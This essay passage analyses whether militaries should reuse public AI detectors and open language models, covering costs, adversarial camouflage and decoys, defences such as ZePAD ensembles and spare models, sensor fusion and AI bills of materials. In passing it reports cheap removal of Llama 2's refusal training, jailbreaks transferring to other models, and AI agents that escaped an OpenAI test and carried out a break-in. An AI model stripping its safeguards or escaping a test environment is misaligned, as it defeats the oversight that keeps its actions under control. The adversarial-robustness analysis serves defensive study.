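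A suspicious pattern could provide better evidence than the lack of reports. Researchers could copy it onto pictures of plain trucks, run these through public detectors, and repeat the test with the same colours rearranged at random. If the original fooled one detector far more often than the rearranged versions did, but had no such advantage on the other detectors, its makers had probably developed it using that detector or a closely related one.

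## What do militaries gain by reusing public components?

Militaries see the benefits of reusing public components within days, while nobody has publicly confirmed an attack on a known military model. A military that builds its own model gives up some of those benefits for protection against a threat it can't measure. It gives up less by building a small detector than by building a large language model, which costs far more.

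### Days to train, weeks to label

Voron, a Ukrainian target-recognition prototype, shows how quickly one person can adapt a public detector. Its developer, Shynkarenko, told Root-Nation that he had almost no experience of machine learning when he started. He spent two weeks labelling pictures, then gave himself 48 hours to train and compare two models. The smaller model trained in 40 minutes and the larger in just over seven hours. He had no budget, wrote no code from scratch and relied mainly on AI assistants for advice.

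Labelling took about seven times as long as the training sprint, and the published software and weights couldn't do it. The CSIS study of Ukraine describes the same bottleneck on a larger scale. In 2022 the defence ministry's Avengers team found no product that could classify Russian equipment in drone footage. The ministry lacked the staff to label the footage itself, so volunteers and private companies helped. Fitting a finished product to a drone also takes time. ZIR, which makes a target-detection kit, needs several weeks to a month for each new type of drone. Public components shorten only the work between labelling the data and fitting the product to the drone.

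Shynkarenko labelled about 1,000 pictures a day and checked each one twice, which suggests that many were near-identical frames from the same videos. If similar frames were also among the test pictures, Voron's published score overstates how well it would do on new footage.

Based on his figures, training without anyone else's weights would take roughly six days. The larger model processed about 200,000 pictures an hour on a free processor, so 300 passes through a set of 100,000 pictures would take about 150 hours. An army that trains its own weights on public pictures therefore loses little time, even if it has to repeat the training several times. It loses much more if it also wants the pictures to be private, because one person labelling at Shynkarenko's pace would need about 100 days to prepare that many.

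### Cheap modules, expensive models

The Fourth Law told CSIS that its guidance module, which includes a camera, a small computer and software, costs about $50 to $100. CSIS's interviewees agreed that autonomous guidance on the final approach raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. One or two drones can then often achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine.

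Suppose a drone costs $500, an invented price, and a module adds $100. If guidance raises the success rate from 15 to 75 percent, the average cost of a successful strike falls from

$$\frac{500}{0.15}\approx \$3{,}333\qquad\text{to}\qquad\frac{600}{0.75}=\$800 .$$

If the enemy then studied the software and cut the success rate to 30 percent, a successful strike would cost $2,000, much less than without guidance. The module saves money as long as the success rate stays above 18 percent. An army may therefore be rational to field software that it expects the enemy to study.

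However, this argument supports guidance in general, since a private model of equal accuracy would save as much. The gain is also smaller for the best pilots, who typically succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time by hand, according to the same study. Some of these drones may not contain a public detector.

A private model adds a fixed development cost. If that cost is $5 million, another invented figure, it adds $500 to each of 10,000 drones but only $5 to each of a million. A defence ministry that orders one standard module in bulk could absorb it easily, but a start-up that sells a few thousand modules probably couldn't.

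For language models, a common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token of text:

$$C\approx 6ND ,$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. A model with 13 billion weights, the size of the Llama model behind the Chinese chatbot ChatBIT, would need about 1.56 × 10²³ operations to train on two trillion tokens. Assume that a rented chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. The training then takes about 108,000 chip-hours and costs about $217,000.

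At the same prices, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $139 million. In 2023, the Biden administration required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold almost no model had reached when *Mind the Gap* appeared in 2024. Both estimates leave out salaries, data and failed attempts, which could easily cost more than the chips.

Adapting an existing model is much cheaper than training a new one. *Public Safety*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 to remove the training that made a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights refuse dangerous requests. The model still performed as well as before. Teaching a model military subjects takes more work, so $200 is closer to a minimum than to a typical price.

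Most armies could afford to train a small language model from scratch, but it would be much less capable than the best commercial models. Matching those would cost far more. A 2024 CSIS brief on open models estimated that industry leaders had spent tens of billions of dollars developing and deploying their most advanced models.

### Thirty days from public release

American policy now strongly favours reuse. On January 9, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued a strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to arrange with suppliers to put the latest models into service within 30 days of their public release. He made this a primary criterion for buying models. "Speed wins", he wrote, adding that the Pentagon had to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't fully behave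 as intended. He also set up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law.

President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies on June 5. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told them to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay" and to adapt commercial or open-source AI. They may customise a system or build their own where a commercial one is unsuitable "due to security or mission limitations". Reuse is therefore the default, but concern about what an adversary could learn is grounds for an exception. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

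Trump also gave agencies 120 days, until October 3, to revise their buying procedures and close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. One official estimated to Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid subscription to Claude. The official blamed missing connections to email and other software more than the models themselves.

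Approval can take much longer than 30 days. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they arrived on August 31, 2026. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing. Hegseth's deadline is about keeping models up to date, though, and an approved supplier's update may go faster than its first approval.

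Because the deadline runs from a model's public release, an adversary can start studying the model before American forces use it, and can guess roughly when that use will begin. But with frequent updates, anything the adversary prepares against one version will be useful for less time. The public text of the strategy doesn't discuss this trade-off, although Hegseth also issued a classified annex.

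Both documents also address the shortage of trained people. Hegseth told each part of the department to use special hiring and pay powers and to submit an AI hiring plan within 60 days. Trump ordered a reserve of outside AI specialists that the government could call on. Neither document gives a figure for the shortage, though the CSIS brief lists AI talent as one area where American demand exceeds supply.

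Reuse eases the shortage because companies and volunteers maintain the shared software and adapting a detector takes less skill than designing one. A newcomer like Shynkarenko can adapt one in a few weeks. Reuse also helps the enemy, because anyone who has used the same public detector in a civilian job already knows much of what they need to study it.

### The case for open models

Speed and price are reasons to use any commercial model, but the CSIS brief gives further reasons to prefer models with published weights. One is that military models need retraining as conditions change, and if the weights are open, the Pentagon can have other companies compete for the work. CSIS compares this with a US Army helicopter programme worth nearly $70 billion. The Army rejected a bid $3.6 billion below the winner's because the bid didn't fully meet the requirements for a modular design, and chose a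 company that would hand over the technical data needed for maintenance.

Open weights also protect an army if it loses its supplier. Trump's memorandum requires that no company or adversary be able to disable a system American forces depend on, or to alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. An army that runs an open model on its own computers automatically meets much of that requirement. The Pentagon, by contrast, had to move its classified systems to other companies' models after its dispute with Anthropic.

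CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and recommends measuring the effect on costs. Its reasoning about maintenance seems sound, but it concerns the Pentagon's relations with its suppliers and leaves out an enemy who examines the same weights.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, makes a stronger claim. TechSpot quotes him as saying that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source". *ΗΠΑ* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima, reports that he has also argued that open models often suit national security better because people can fully understand and easily adapt them. Nvidia has an interest in this view, because it publishes open models and sells the chips that run them. "Fully understand" is also too strong. Although anyone can inspect an open model's weights, those billions of numbers don't show how it will respond to every input.

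Huang's claim is more convincing for some kinds of security than for others. An army that has a model's weights can keep its data on its own computers and test the model thoroughly before using it. NTIA also expects outside researchers to find flaws that developers have missed. But it warns that work on open models can show attackers how to exploit closed ones, and cites a method of getting around Llama 2's restrictions that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. Nobody can recall published weights, so even if an army stops using a model after researchers find a serious flaw, the enemy keeps its copy.

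Closed models can block legitimate security work. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in by AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test. The commercial AI services it tried blocked the work because their safety controls couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

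Ondrejka, the chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, argues that American open models are a defence asset because classified networks need models that run on their own hardware. He acknowledges his commercial interest and notes that the best free models increasingly come from China. Avoiding Chinese models would leave an adversary with fewer candidates when it guesses which open model American forces use, but adopting one would make those forces depend on a component that its makers probably know better than they do.

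Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* that militaries may need to insulate their AI from commercial foundation models. They add that models built for one military purpose do that job better than general ones. Ukraine's experience with small, specialised detectors supports them on accuracy. But developers can make a narrow model from public weights, so an army doesn't have to give up public components to get that accuracy.

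### Why a detector has no key

Supporters of openness can also cite the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key, a short secret that the users can change. If detectors worked the same way, an army could safely use a public one.

A modern cipher turns a message M into a coded text

$$T=E_k(M),$$

where everyone may know the method E and only the users know the key k. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Decoding with a key that has one wrong digit produces gibberish, so a nearly correct key is no use by itself. If a key leaks, the army issues another, and the old one doesn't help the enemy read new messages.

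The closest thing to a key in a fine-tuned detector is the private change Δ that training made to the public weights w₀:

$$w=w_0+\Delta .$$

The enemy knows the public weights, w₀, but not the changes made by fine-tuning, Δ. Attacks that Lei and colleagues computed from w₀ alone mostly still worked on image classifiers after full fine-tuning, though heavier military training might weaken such attacks a lot. Keeping Δ secret doesn't protect a model as a key would, because an approximate copy of a detector can be useful to an attacker, unlike an approximate key.

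Developers also can't choose Δ freely. A cipher works equally well with almost any key, so its users can pick one at random, but a detector with random weights doesn't work. Developers can produce a new Δ by retraining, but this requires footage and testing, and models trained on similar pictures tend to share weaknesses. The army then has to load the new weights onto every drone already in stock.

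Kerckhoffs's principle assumes a system that can withstand an enemy who knows how it works. Cryptographers have attacked published ciphers for decades, and armies can use the ones that survived. Researchers have also attacked published detectors, and in digital tests they usually succeed. When outsiders find a bug in ordinary software, its developers can often fix the faulty lines, but nobody has found a comparable repair for a neural network's sensitivity to altered images.

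Kerckhoffs's principle therefore gives an army no reason to trust a detector just because it is public. It doesn't favour a secret detector either, because an army that relies on the enemy never learning the design is taking the risk Kerckhoffs warned about. The principle does imply that an army should be able to replace a model quickly. Hegseth's strategy requires modular systems whose parts can be swapped at commercial speed, mainly so that American forces can keep up with new products, but this would also help them after a leak.

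### When both sides use the same detector

Russian and Ukrainian developers can download the same YOLO object-detection weights. Both armies need a free detector that runs on a cheap computer, though no published evidence shows that they use the same one. If they did, each could practise on the model used in the other's drones.

A shared weakness does more harm to the side that relies more on automatic detection. Suppose that one army's drones pass over 1,000 enemy vehicles a month and the other's pass over 400, and that countermeasures cut both armies' detection rates from 70 to 30 percent. The first army loses 400 detections a month and the second loses 160. The harm is also greater for a side whose pilots are less able to find targets by eye.

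A shared detector also makes a countermeasure harder to use. If an army paints its trucks with a pattern that defeats the detector, its own drones may fail to recognise the trucks, which matters if their software is supposed to avoid friendly vehicles. The enemy can also photograph and copy the pattern. An army that finds a weakness in the detector might do best to retrain its own version and keep the weakness secret, so that the enemy's version stays vulnerable. This weakens the argument that public inspection makes open models safer, because in wartime the people most motivated to find a flaw have good reason not to report it.

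In his memorandum, Trump tells US intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI that threatens the country, from hardware to applications. When a foreign army builds on a public model, American analysts can get that part of the system without espionage.

### How long does the head start last?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an army can field a fine-tuned public detector in month 2 of a war. It finds 70 percent of targets until month 8, when the enemy's countermeasures cut the rate to 30 percent. A custom detector with a private architecture and weights is ready in month 14 and keeps finding 70 percent.

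One way to compare the two detectors is to multiply the detection rate by the months in service. By month t, from month 14 onwards, the totals are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{reused:}\quad & 0.7\times 6+0.3\,(t-8)\\
\text{bespoke:}\quad & 0.7\,(t-14)
\end{aligned}$$

The totals are equal in month 29, at 10.5 each. Until then, the army has gained more from the reused detector, even though the detector has spent 21 of its 27 months in service at the lower rate.

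More generally, let a be the month in which the reused model enters service, e the month in which countermeasures take effect and b the month in which the bespoke model arrives. If h is the high detection rate and l the low one, the bespoke model catches up in month

$$t^*=e+\frac{h}{h-l}\,(b-a).$$

With these numbers, the date moves back by 1.75 months for each month the bespoke model is late, and by one month for each extra month before countermeasures take effect. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

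| Change to the example | Bespoke model catches up in |
|---|---|
| None | Month 29 |
| One retraining restores the reused model to 70% from month 12 to month 18 | Month 35 |
| The army keeps retraining, so each six months at 70% is followed by four at 30% | Month 59 |
| Countermeasures cut the reused model only to 60% | Month 92 |
| Countermeasures already in use hold the bespoke model to 50% | Month 44 |
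| The bespoke design leaks in month 20, and its rate falls to 30% | Never |

Retraining delays the date when the bespoke model catches up so much because the reused model's early start gives it a lead of 8.4 on this measure, and that lead shrinks by only 0.4 for each month at 30 percent instead of 70. The bespoke model needs 21 such months to catch up. If the army could retrain within one month after every six good ones, the bespoke model would not catch up until month 149, more than 12 years after the start.

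The size of the drop matters just as much. A fall from 70 to 30 percent is severe, considering how poorly printed patches worked in RAND's field test. The drop for the bespoke model is realistic, because patterns made for one detector often worked on others in digital tests.

If the bespoke model's design leaks before month 29, the model never catches up, because both models then find 30 percent and the reused one keeps its lead. The army therefore has to keep the design secret for its first 15 months in service. It has only a 46 percent chance of doing so if the chance of a leak is 5 percent a month, and a 74 percent chance if it is 2 percent a month.

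The measure weights every month equally, which can mislead a commander. The bespoke detector arrives in month 14 and from then on finds more than twice as many targets a month as the exposed one. An army that expects the decisive offensive in month 20 should prefer the bespoke detector, even though its total will still be lower then, but the detector comes too late for an army that is struggling to survive the first year.

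The military could also field the public detector first and replace it with the custom one in month 14. It would spend only six months at the lower rate, but it would have to pay for both projects, and the custom detector would need experienced engineers, who are already hard to find.

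## Can a military reuse public components and still deny the knowledge?

A military can't take back a public model that an adversary has already downloaded. It can still modify its own version until the public one is a poor guide to it, replace the model before the adversary can use what it has prepared, add a sensor that the same attack won't fool, or keep secret which public model it used. Researchers have tested most of these measures only on image classifiers and with digital changes to the images, so the results are at best a rough indication of how the measures would work for a detector on a drone.

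### Changing the model

Full fine-tuning on private footage adds little work, because developers who adapt a public detector usually retrain it anyway. In tests on classifiers, full fine-tuning weakened attacks through a surrogate much more than attacks on the backbone itself. An adversary that expects fine-tuning can fine-tune its own copies of the public detector on similar footage.

Robust training changes what the model learns from. Instead of lowering the loss on pictures as they are, adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make within a limit:

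$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_w(x+d),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Developers protect a model by repeatedly attacking it themselves and training it on the results, which usually makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures. According to *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, from February 2026, an earlier defence for public backbones called Gen-AF raised accuracy under attack from 36 to 62 percent but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 82 to 69 percent. At those rates, the defence would improve a drone's overall accuracy only if more than about a third of the vehicles it met carried a pattern designed to fool its model.

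The researchers designed their own method, ZePAD, to avoid this loss. The defender follows five steps:

1. Download a second public backbone, pretrained by a different method from the first.
2. Add computed noise to the defender's own pictures and train both backbones on the altered versions. The loss penalises wrong labels. It also penalises changes in how far apart the pictures' features lie, so that the backbones keep most of what they learned in pretraining.
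3. Train a third backbone privately, using only unaltered pictures.
4. Freeze all three backbones and train new final layers on each.
5. Combine the three models' answers to each new picture. If model i gives its favourite label the probability m_i, its weight in the final answer is proportional to

$$c_i=m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)} .$$

A model with 90 percent confidence gets about six times the weight of one with 50 percent confidence. The private model was trained only on unaltered pictures and tends to be most confident about those, while the hardened models tend to be most confident about altered ones.

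The table gives average accuracy for backbones pretrained on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 10 steps out of 255. In the last column, the attacker had both public backbones instead of one.

| Pictures | Unaltered, no defence | Unaltered, ZePAD | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, ZePAD | Attacked, ZePAD, both backbones known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 94% | 22% | 78% | 80% |
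| STL10 | 83% | 83% | 52% | 73% | 76% |
| Animals | 89% | 98% | 54% | 88% | 87% |
| Traffic signs | 79% | 95% | 17% | 75% | 81% |
| ImageNet, 20 labels | 63% | 73% | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| House numbers | 66% | 95% | 13% | 87% | 89% |

ZePAD gives substantial protection, but it still loses 8 to 20 points of accuracy when the attacker knows one backbone. Knowing both made little difference on average. However, the last column comes from different pairs of backbones, and with two of the ten pairs, accuracy on the ImageNet pictures fell to 31 and 40 percent.

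The gains on unaltered pictures probably come mostly from training a backbone on the defender's own pictures, rather than from the defence itself. They are largest where the public backbone suited the task badly, as with house numbers, and where such training would help anyway. In one test on animals, removing the private backbone cut accuracy on unaltered pictures from 92 to 85 percent, the same as with no defence. An army that fully fine-tunes its model already gets some of this benefit.

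Nobody has reported testing ZePAD against an attacker who knows the whole system. The paper calls the test in the last column white-box, but a true white-box attacker would also have the hardened weights, the private backbone and the weighting rule, and would compute a gradient through all of them together. The weighting rule looks like a good target. Suppose the two hardened models each classify a picture as a tank with 60 percent confidence, and an attacker makes the private model classify it as a truck with 99 percent confidence. The private model then gets about 73 percent of the total weight and the answer is "truck", whereas a majority vote would have given "tank". An attacker who steals the private model or trains a good copy may well find it the easiest of the three to mislead, because it has never been trained on altered pictures.

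The ZePAD tests limited attacks to changes of 10 steps out of 255, but paint isn't bound by that limit. When the researchers raised it to 16, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack fell from 79 to 58 percent. They also used only attacks that aim for any wrong label. Three months later, the same three researchers and three others published the attack by Lei and colleagues, which produces a chosen label. The ZePAD tests also left out detectors, because swapping a separately trained backbone into one would probably work poorly.

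ZePAD took about 30 percent longer to run than a single model and used more than twice the memory, 157 megabytes instead of 67. The researchers measured this on a powerful desktop graphics card, which can do many calculations at once. A cheap drone computer might have to run ZePAD's three models one after another, which would cut its frame rate to about a third.

### Varying the model

Much of ZePAD's protection comes from using several models. In the animal test, combining three backbones without any adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 35 to 59 percent, and adversarial training added another 15 points. Adding more backbones didn't reliably help. The voting rule can matter more than the number of models. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 78 percent with ZePAD's rule, 76 percent with a plain average, and 26 percent with a rule based on entropy, a measure of how evenly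 a model spreads its probability over the labels.

An army could keep secret which backbones are in such an ensemble. Twenty popular backbones make 1,140 possible sets of three, but the adversary doesn't have to guess the set, because it can prepare one weaker pattern against many of the twenty at once. The army can make this harder by choosing backbones pretrained on different images, since those seem to share fewer weaknesses.

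A military can also crop and rescale each frame at random before the model receives it, so that the adversary can't know the exact input. This probably adds little protection against a well-designed patch. Patch designers such as Du and colleagues already average over random changes to the picture, and an adversary who learned of the random cropping and rescaling could include them in that average.

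Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend a more systematic version, in which an army runs each picture at several sizes through models built for those sizes and compares the results. They argue that a pattern that fools one model is unlikely to fool all of them, and that disagreement between the models could prompt a person to check the picture. This recommendation is untested, and it multiplies the computing required. They also suggest an option that needs less computing, a single model that recognises targets at the smallest possible size, which forces the adversary to use very large patterns.

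One experiment tested an extreme form of processing, which shuffled the pixels of every picture in a way that an adversary would find hard to copy. Attacks became much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model. The pixel order is the part of a detector that most resembles a cipher key, because a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has more than 10²⁶⁰⁰ possible arrangements. But shuffling also cut the model's accuracy by 20 percent, from 73 percent to either 53 or 58 percent, depending on whether the figure means percentage points or a proportion.

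Shuffling also scatters the edges and textures that a public backbone detects, which would make the pretrained weights nearly useless and defeat the purpose of reuse. Every drone has to carry the shuffling order. An adversary who reads it from a captured drone can compute the gradient on the shuffled picture and put the gradient's entries back in order, which restores the full white-box attack.

### Spare models on the shelf

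The RAND team also tested "shelved models". The army splits its training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, and fields one. If it learns that somebody has probably stolen the weights, it discards that model and fields the next. The thief's attack is then designed for a model the army no longer uses.

Splitting the training data among several models leaves each model with less to learn from. Under a black-box attack, a model trained on all the data kept 18 percent accuracy, while three models trained on a third each kept 10 to 12 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting does more harm than good unless the army has unlimited data or theft is very likely.

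Their figures allow a rough estimate of how likely. A single model trained on all the data keeps 18 percent if its weights stay secret and 8 percent if they don't. Let π be the probability of theft, and suppose that the split models keep 11 percent either way. Splitting is then better when

$$18(1-\pi)+8\pi<11,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad\pi>0.7 .$$

An army could instead train every spare model on all of its data. When RAND's attacker trained a surrogate with the target's architecture and data, the target's accuracy fell to 10 percent. A spare trained on all the data would therefore probably be about 10 percent accurate against an adversary who had stolen another such spare. The table compares the options.

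| | Weights still secret | Weights stolen, spare fielded if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no spare | 18% | 8% |
| Spares trained on all the data | 18% | about 10% |
| Spares trained on a third each | 10–12% | 10–12% |

Splitting the training data among models gains at most 2 points after a theft, compared with keeping spare models trained on all the data, and loses 6 to 8 points before one. This comparison assumes that an attack built on one of the split-data models works no better against another than the black-box attack did. It also leaves out accuracy on unaltered pictures, which the smaller data sets probably reduced.

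Shelving, or keeping spare models in reserve, suits public components poorly because the army waits for a sign of theft before it switches models. An adversary can download a public base model, so there is no theft to detect. If every spare was built from that same base model, the adversary still has the same starting point after a switch. Spares built on different public base models would make more sense, but RAND didn't test them.

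### Replacing the model

Zhang and colleagues compare AI with electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar. The advantage went to the side that was faster at noticing a defeated device and replacing it. For AI, they estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, deploying a software update takes hours, and training people in new tactics takes weeks. They call the time to notice an attack "highly variable" because it depends on luck, how often people check the model's work, and statistical alerts.

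The pattern keeps working for the total

$$T=T_{\text{notice}}+T_{\text{develop}}+T_{\text{deploy}},$$

and the first term is likely to be the largest. Suppose a patterned truck passes an army's cameras 20 times a day, people review one in every 1,000 clips in which the detector found nothing, and they spot the truck 80 percent of the time. They will then wait an average of

$$\frac{1}{20\times0.001\times0.8}\approx 63\ \text{days}$$

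for the first sighting. If they review one clip in 100, the wait falls to about six days, a far bigger saving than any faster update could bring. Even then, a single sighting may not raise suspicion, because detectors miss plain trucks too.

ZePAD tests an alarm that flags a picture when the hardened models are clearly more confident than the private one. The alarm was right 83 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 64 percent on house numbers. If the better figure also applied to unaltered vehicles, about 175 of every 1,000 would set off false alarms. Crude tricks may be easier to notice. In RAND's sound tests, recordings with added static, lower volume or a reduced sampling rate stood out clearly in a statistical plot, while the computed attack was much harder to separate from normal speech.

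Models learn to recognize decoys faster than camouflage, because each decoy that a person rejects becomes a labelled picture for the next round of training, while a truck that stays hidden provides no such picture.

Routine retraining without new pictures may achieve little, judging by how well RAND's attacker did with a freshly trained surrogate. Retraining on pictures of the attacker's pattern works much better, but only after somebody has found the pattern. Changing the base model helps even if the pattern hasn't been found. It probably helps more against decoys than against camouflage, because a decoy has to produce a particular label, and practising on the wrong backbone reduced attackers' success much more when they needed one.

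Updates can also be slower than RAND's estimate. Tzoumas (2026), in *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility*, a white paper on the website of the vendor Latent AI, points out that fielded devices are hard to reach and that updating them is an operational problem. Converting a model to run on a small computer also changes it, so the version on the drone differs from the one inspectors reviewed. If new versions arrive every few weeks, nobody has time to audit one fully before the next arrives. An army that changes its base model often to confuse the enemy therefore knows less about the model its drones are running.

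The adversary also needs time, because it has to infer from its losses that its pattern has stopped working. In the earlier truck example, an army would lose about six trucks in 100 drone passes with a working pattern and about 24 with a poor one, so an army with a busy supply road could notice the change within days. An army hiding a single missile launcher may find out only when it loses the launcher. The side that has retrained its detector can delay the discovery by attacking only some of the patterned trucks it now recognises, but the trucks it spares will deliver their loads.

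### Adding a second kind of sensor

Zhang and colleagues expect a combination of sensors to defeat most printed-pattern attacks, because a printed pattern works on only one kind of sensor. How much the combination helps depends on the rule for combining the sensors' reports. In an invented example, a painted pattern hides a truck from the camera 80 percent of the time, while the radar misses the truck 30 percent of the time with or without the pattern. A painted decoy fools the camera 80 percent of the time and the radar 10 percent. The two sensors' errors are independent.

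| Share reported as a truck | Camera alone | Radar alone | If either sensor reports it | Only if both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real truck with the pattern | 20% | 70% | 76% | 14% |
| Decoy | 80% | 10% | 82% | 8% |

No single rule is good at both finding hidden vehicles and rejecting decoys. An army that worries about missing hidden vehicles should flag anything that either sensor detects and send the results to a person, who can reject the decoys. The choice is much harder for a weapon with no operator.

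A majority vote among three sensors can fail too. Zhang and colleagues examined the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, and two of the three failed to detect her correctly. The software also discarded its record of her movement whenever its label for her changed, which happened at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. A pattern that only makes a detector's labels keep changing could cause a drone's tracking software to lose its records in the same way. The RAND team recommends that software keep a continuous record of each object even when its label changes.

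The two sensors' models should also have no public component in common. A shared component is easy to overlook because researchers usually treat radar images as greyscale photographs and use the same kinds of network for both. If both models are built on the same download, the adversary can prepare paint and reflectors together on a single surrogate. In the example, reflectors that doubled the radar's misses to 60 percent would reduce the chance that at least one sensor reports the target from 76 to 52 percent. RAND's tests do not show how much a shared backbone would help the adversary do this.

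An adversary who learns about the second sensor has to defeat both sensors at once, perhaps with a net that blocks radar as well as light. Such a net costs more than paint, but the second sensor also adds expense, weight and power consumption. A surveillance aircraft can easily carry the extra sensor, but it might double the price of an expendable drone's guidance module.

### Hiding the choice

Keeping the base model's name secret does not reduce accuracy or require more computing. But it gives no protection once a developer reveals the name in an interview, or the enemy captures a drone or identifies the model some other way. It also conflicts with a growing demand that contractors tell the government exactly what their AI contains.

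There are good reasons for that demand. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and that such models were still turning up a year later. Loading one could run an attacker's code on the developer's computer. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as one that PyTorch, a widely used AI library, depended on. When someone discovers a fault like this, an army needs to know at once which of its systems contain the faulty part.

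A military can answer that question with an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components. Tzoumas argues that the American government no longer has a clear view of what it is buying. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told her that companies working on Project Maven had to let the government see their source code, and that it sees far less of today's large models. Microsoft and Google never fully disclosed the training histories of even some well-known vision models, which Tzoumas says already appear in defence-related work.

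American lawmakers have moved towards requiring such lists. *House lawmakers to mark up major defense policy bill* (Friedman, 2025) reported that the House draft of the fiscal 2026 defence bill required one for AI software. Ferraro's *CMMC for AI* describes a broader duty in the final law, which requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. In July 2026 Tzoumas still found no single standard that contractors had to follow.

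A month earlier, Bynum (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, had proposed to bar the Pentagon from buying anything that uses AI unless the contractor supplied a list of every model with its version, supplier and lineage, the datasets used to train or fine-tune it, and the preprocessing applied to those datasets. Contractors would have to provide an updated list within 48 hours of a request.

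Such a list would be more useful to an adversary than most of the sources discussed so far. It would show which public files to download and how the developers had modified them, though it wouldn't contain the private footage or the final weights. The proposal calls for strict access controls and centralised storage to reduce this risk. Central storage is easier to guard, but a single theft could then expose many systems, and each contractor would still need a copy of its own list.

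A technical fix could ease the conflict. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and the proposed lists would include hashes. An ordinary hash hides nothing here, because a thief could compute the hashes of popular public models and look for matches. The army could instead store

$$h=H_k(\text{file}),$$

where the fingerprint also depends on a secret key k. When somebody reports a malicious model, the office that holds the key computes the model's fingerprint and searches every list for it. A thief who has the lists but not the key learns nothing about the models from the fingerprints. Contractors would have to fingerprint the original download, since fine-tuning changes the file. The method also can't replace a readable list for an inspector who wants to judge a system's parts rather than check for a known fault, so somebody would still have to keep the names under guard.

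### Removing knowledge or reducing its value

| Measure | Effect on the adversary's knowledge | Once the adversary learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Training all weights privately from scratch | Removes knowledge of the weights | The weights stay secret, but the adversary can train a similar model |
| Full fine-tuning | Makes it approximate | The adversary fine-tunes its own copies |
| Secret pixel shuffling | Makes it unusable without the arrangement | No loss until someone reads the arrangement from a captured drone |
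| Secret name of the base model | Hides which download to study | Useless once the name is out |
| Robust training and ensembles | Reduce its value | Untested for ZePAD as a whole |
| Retraining and replacement | Shorten its useful life | The adversary starts again |
| Second kind of sensor | Reduces its value | The adversary must defeat both sensors |

Only training from scratch in private permanently keeps an adversary from knowing the weights. An army that does this can still use public architectures and images, but not pretrained weights. It could afford this for a small detector, but lacking only the weights barely hindered RAND's attackers. If the same is true of detectors, the army would be better protected by spending the money on a second sensor and on people who check for what the detector missed.
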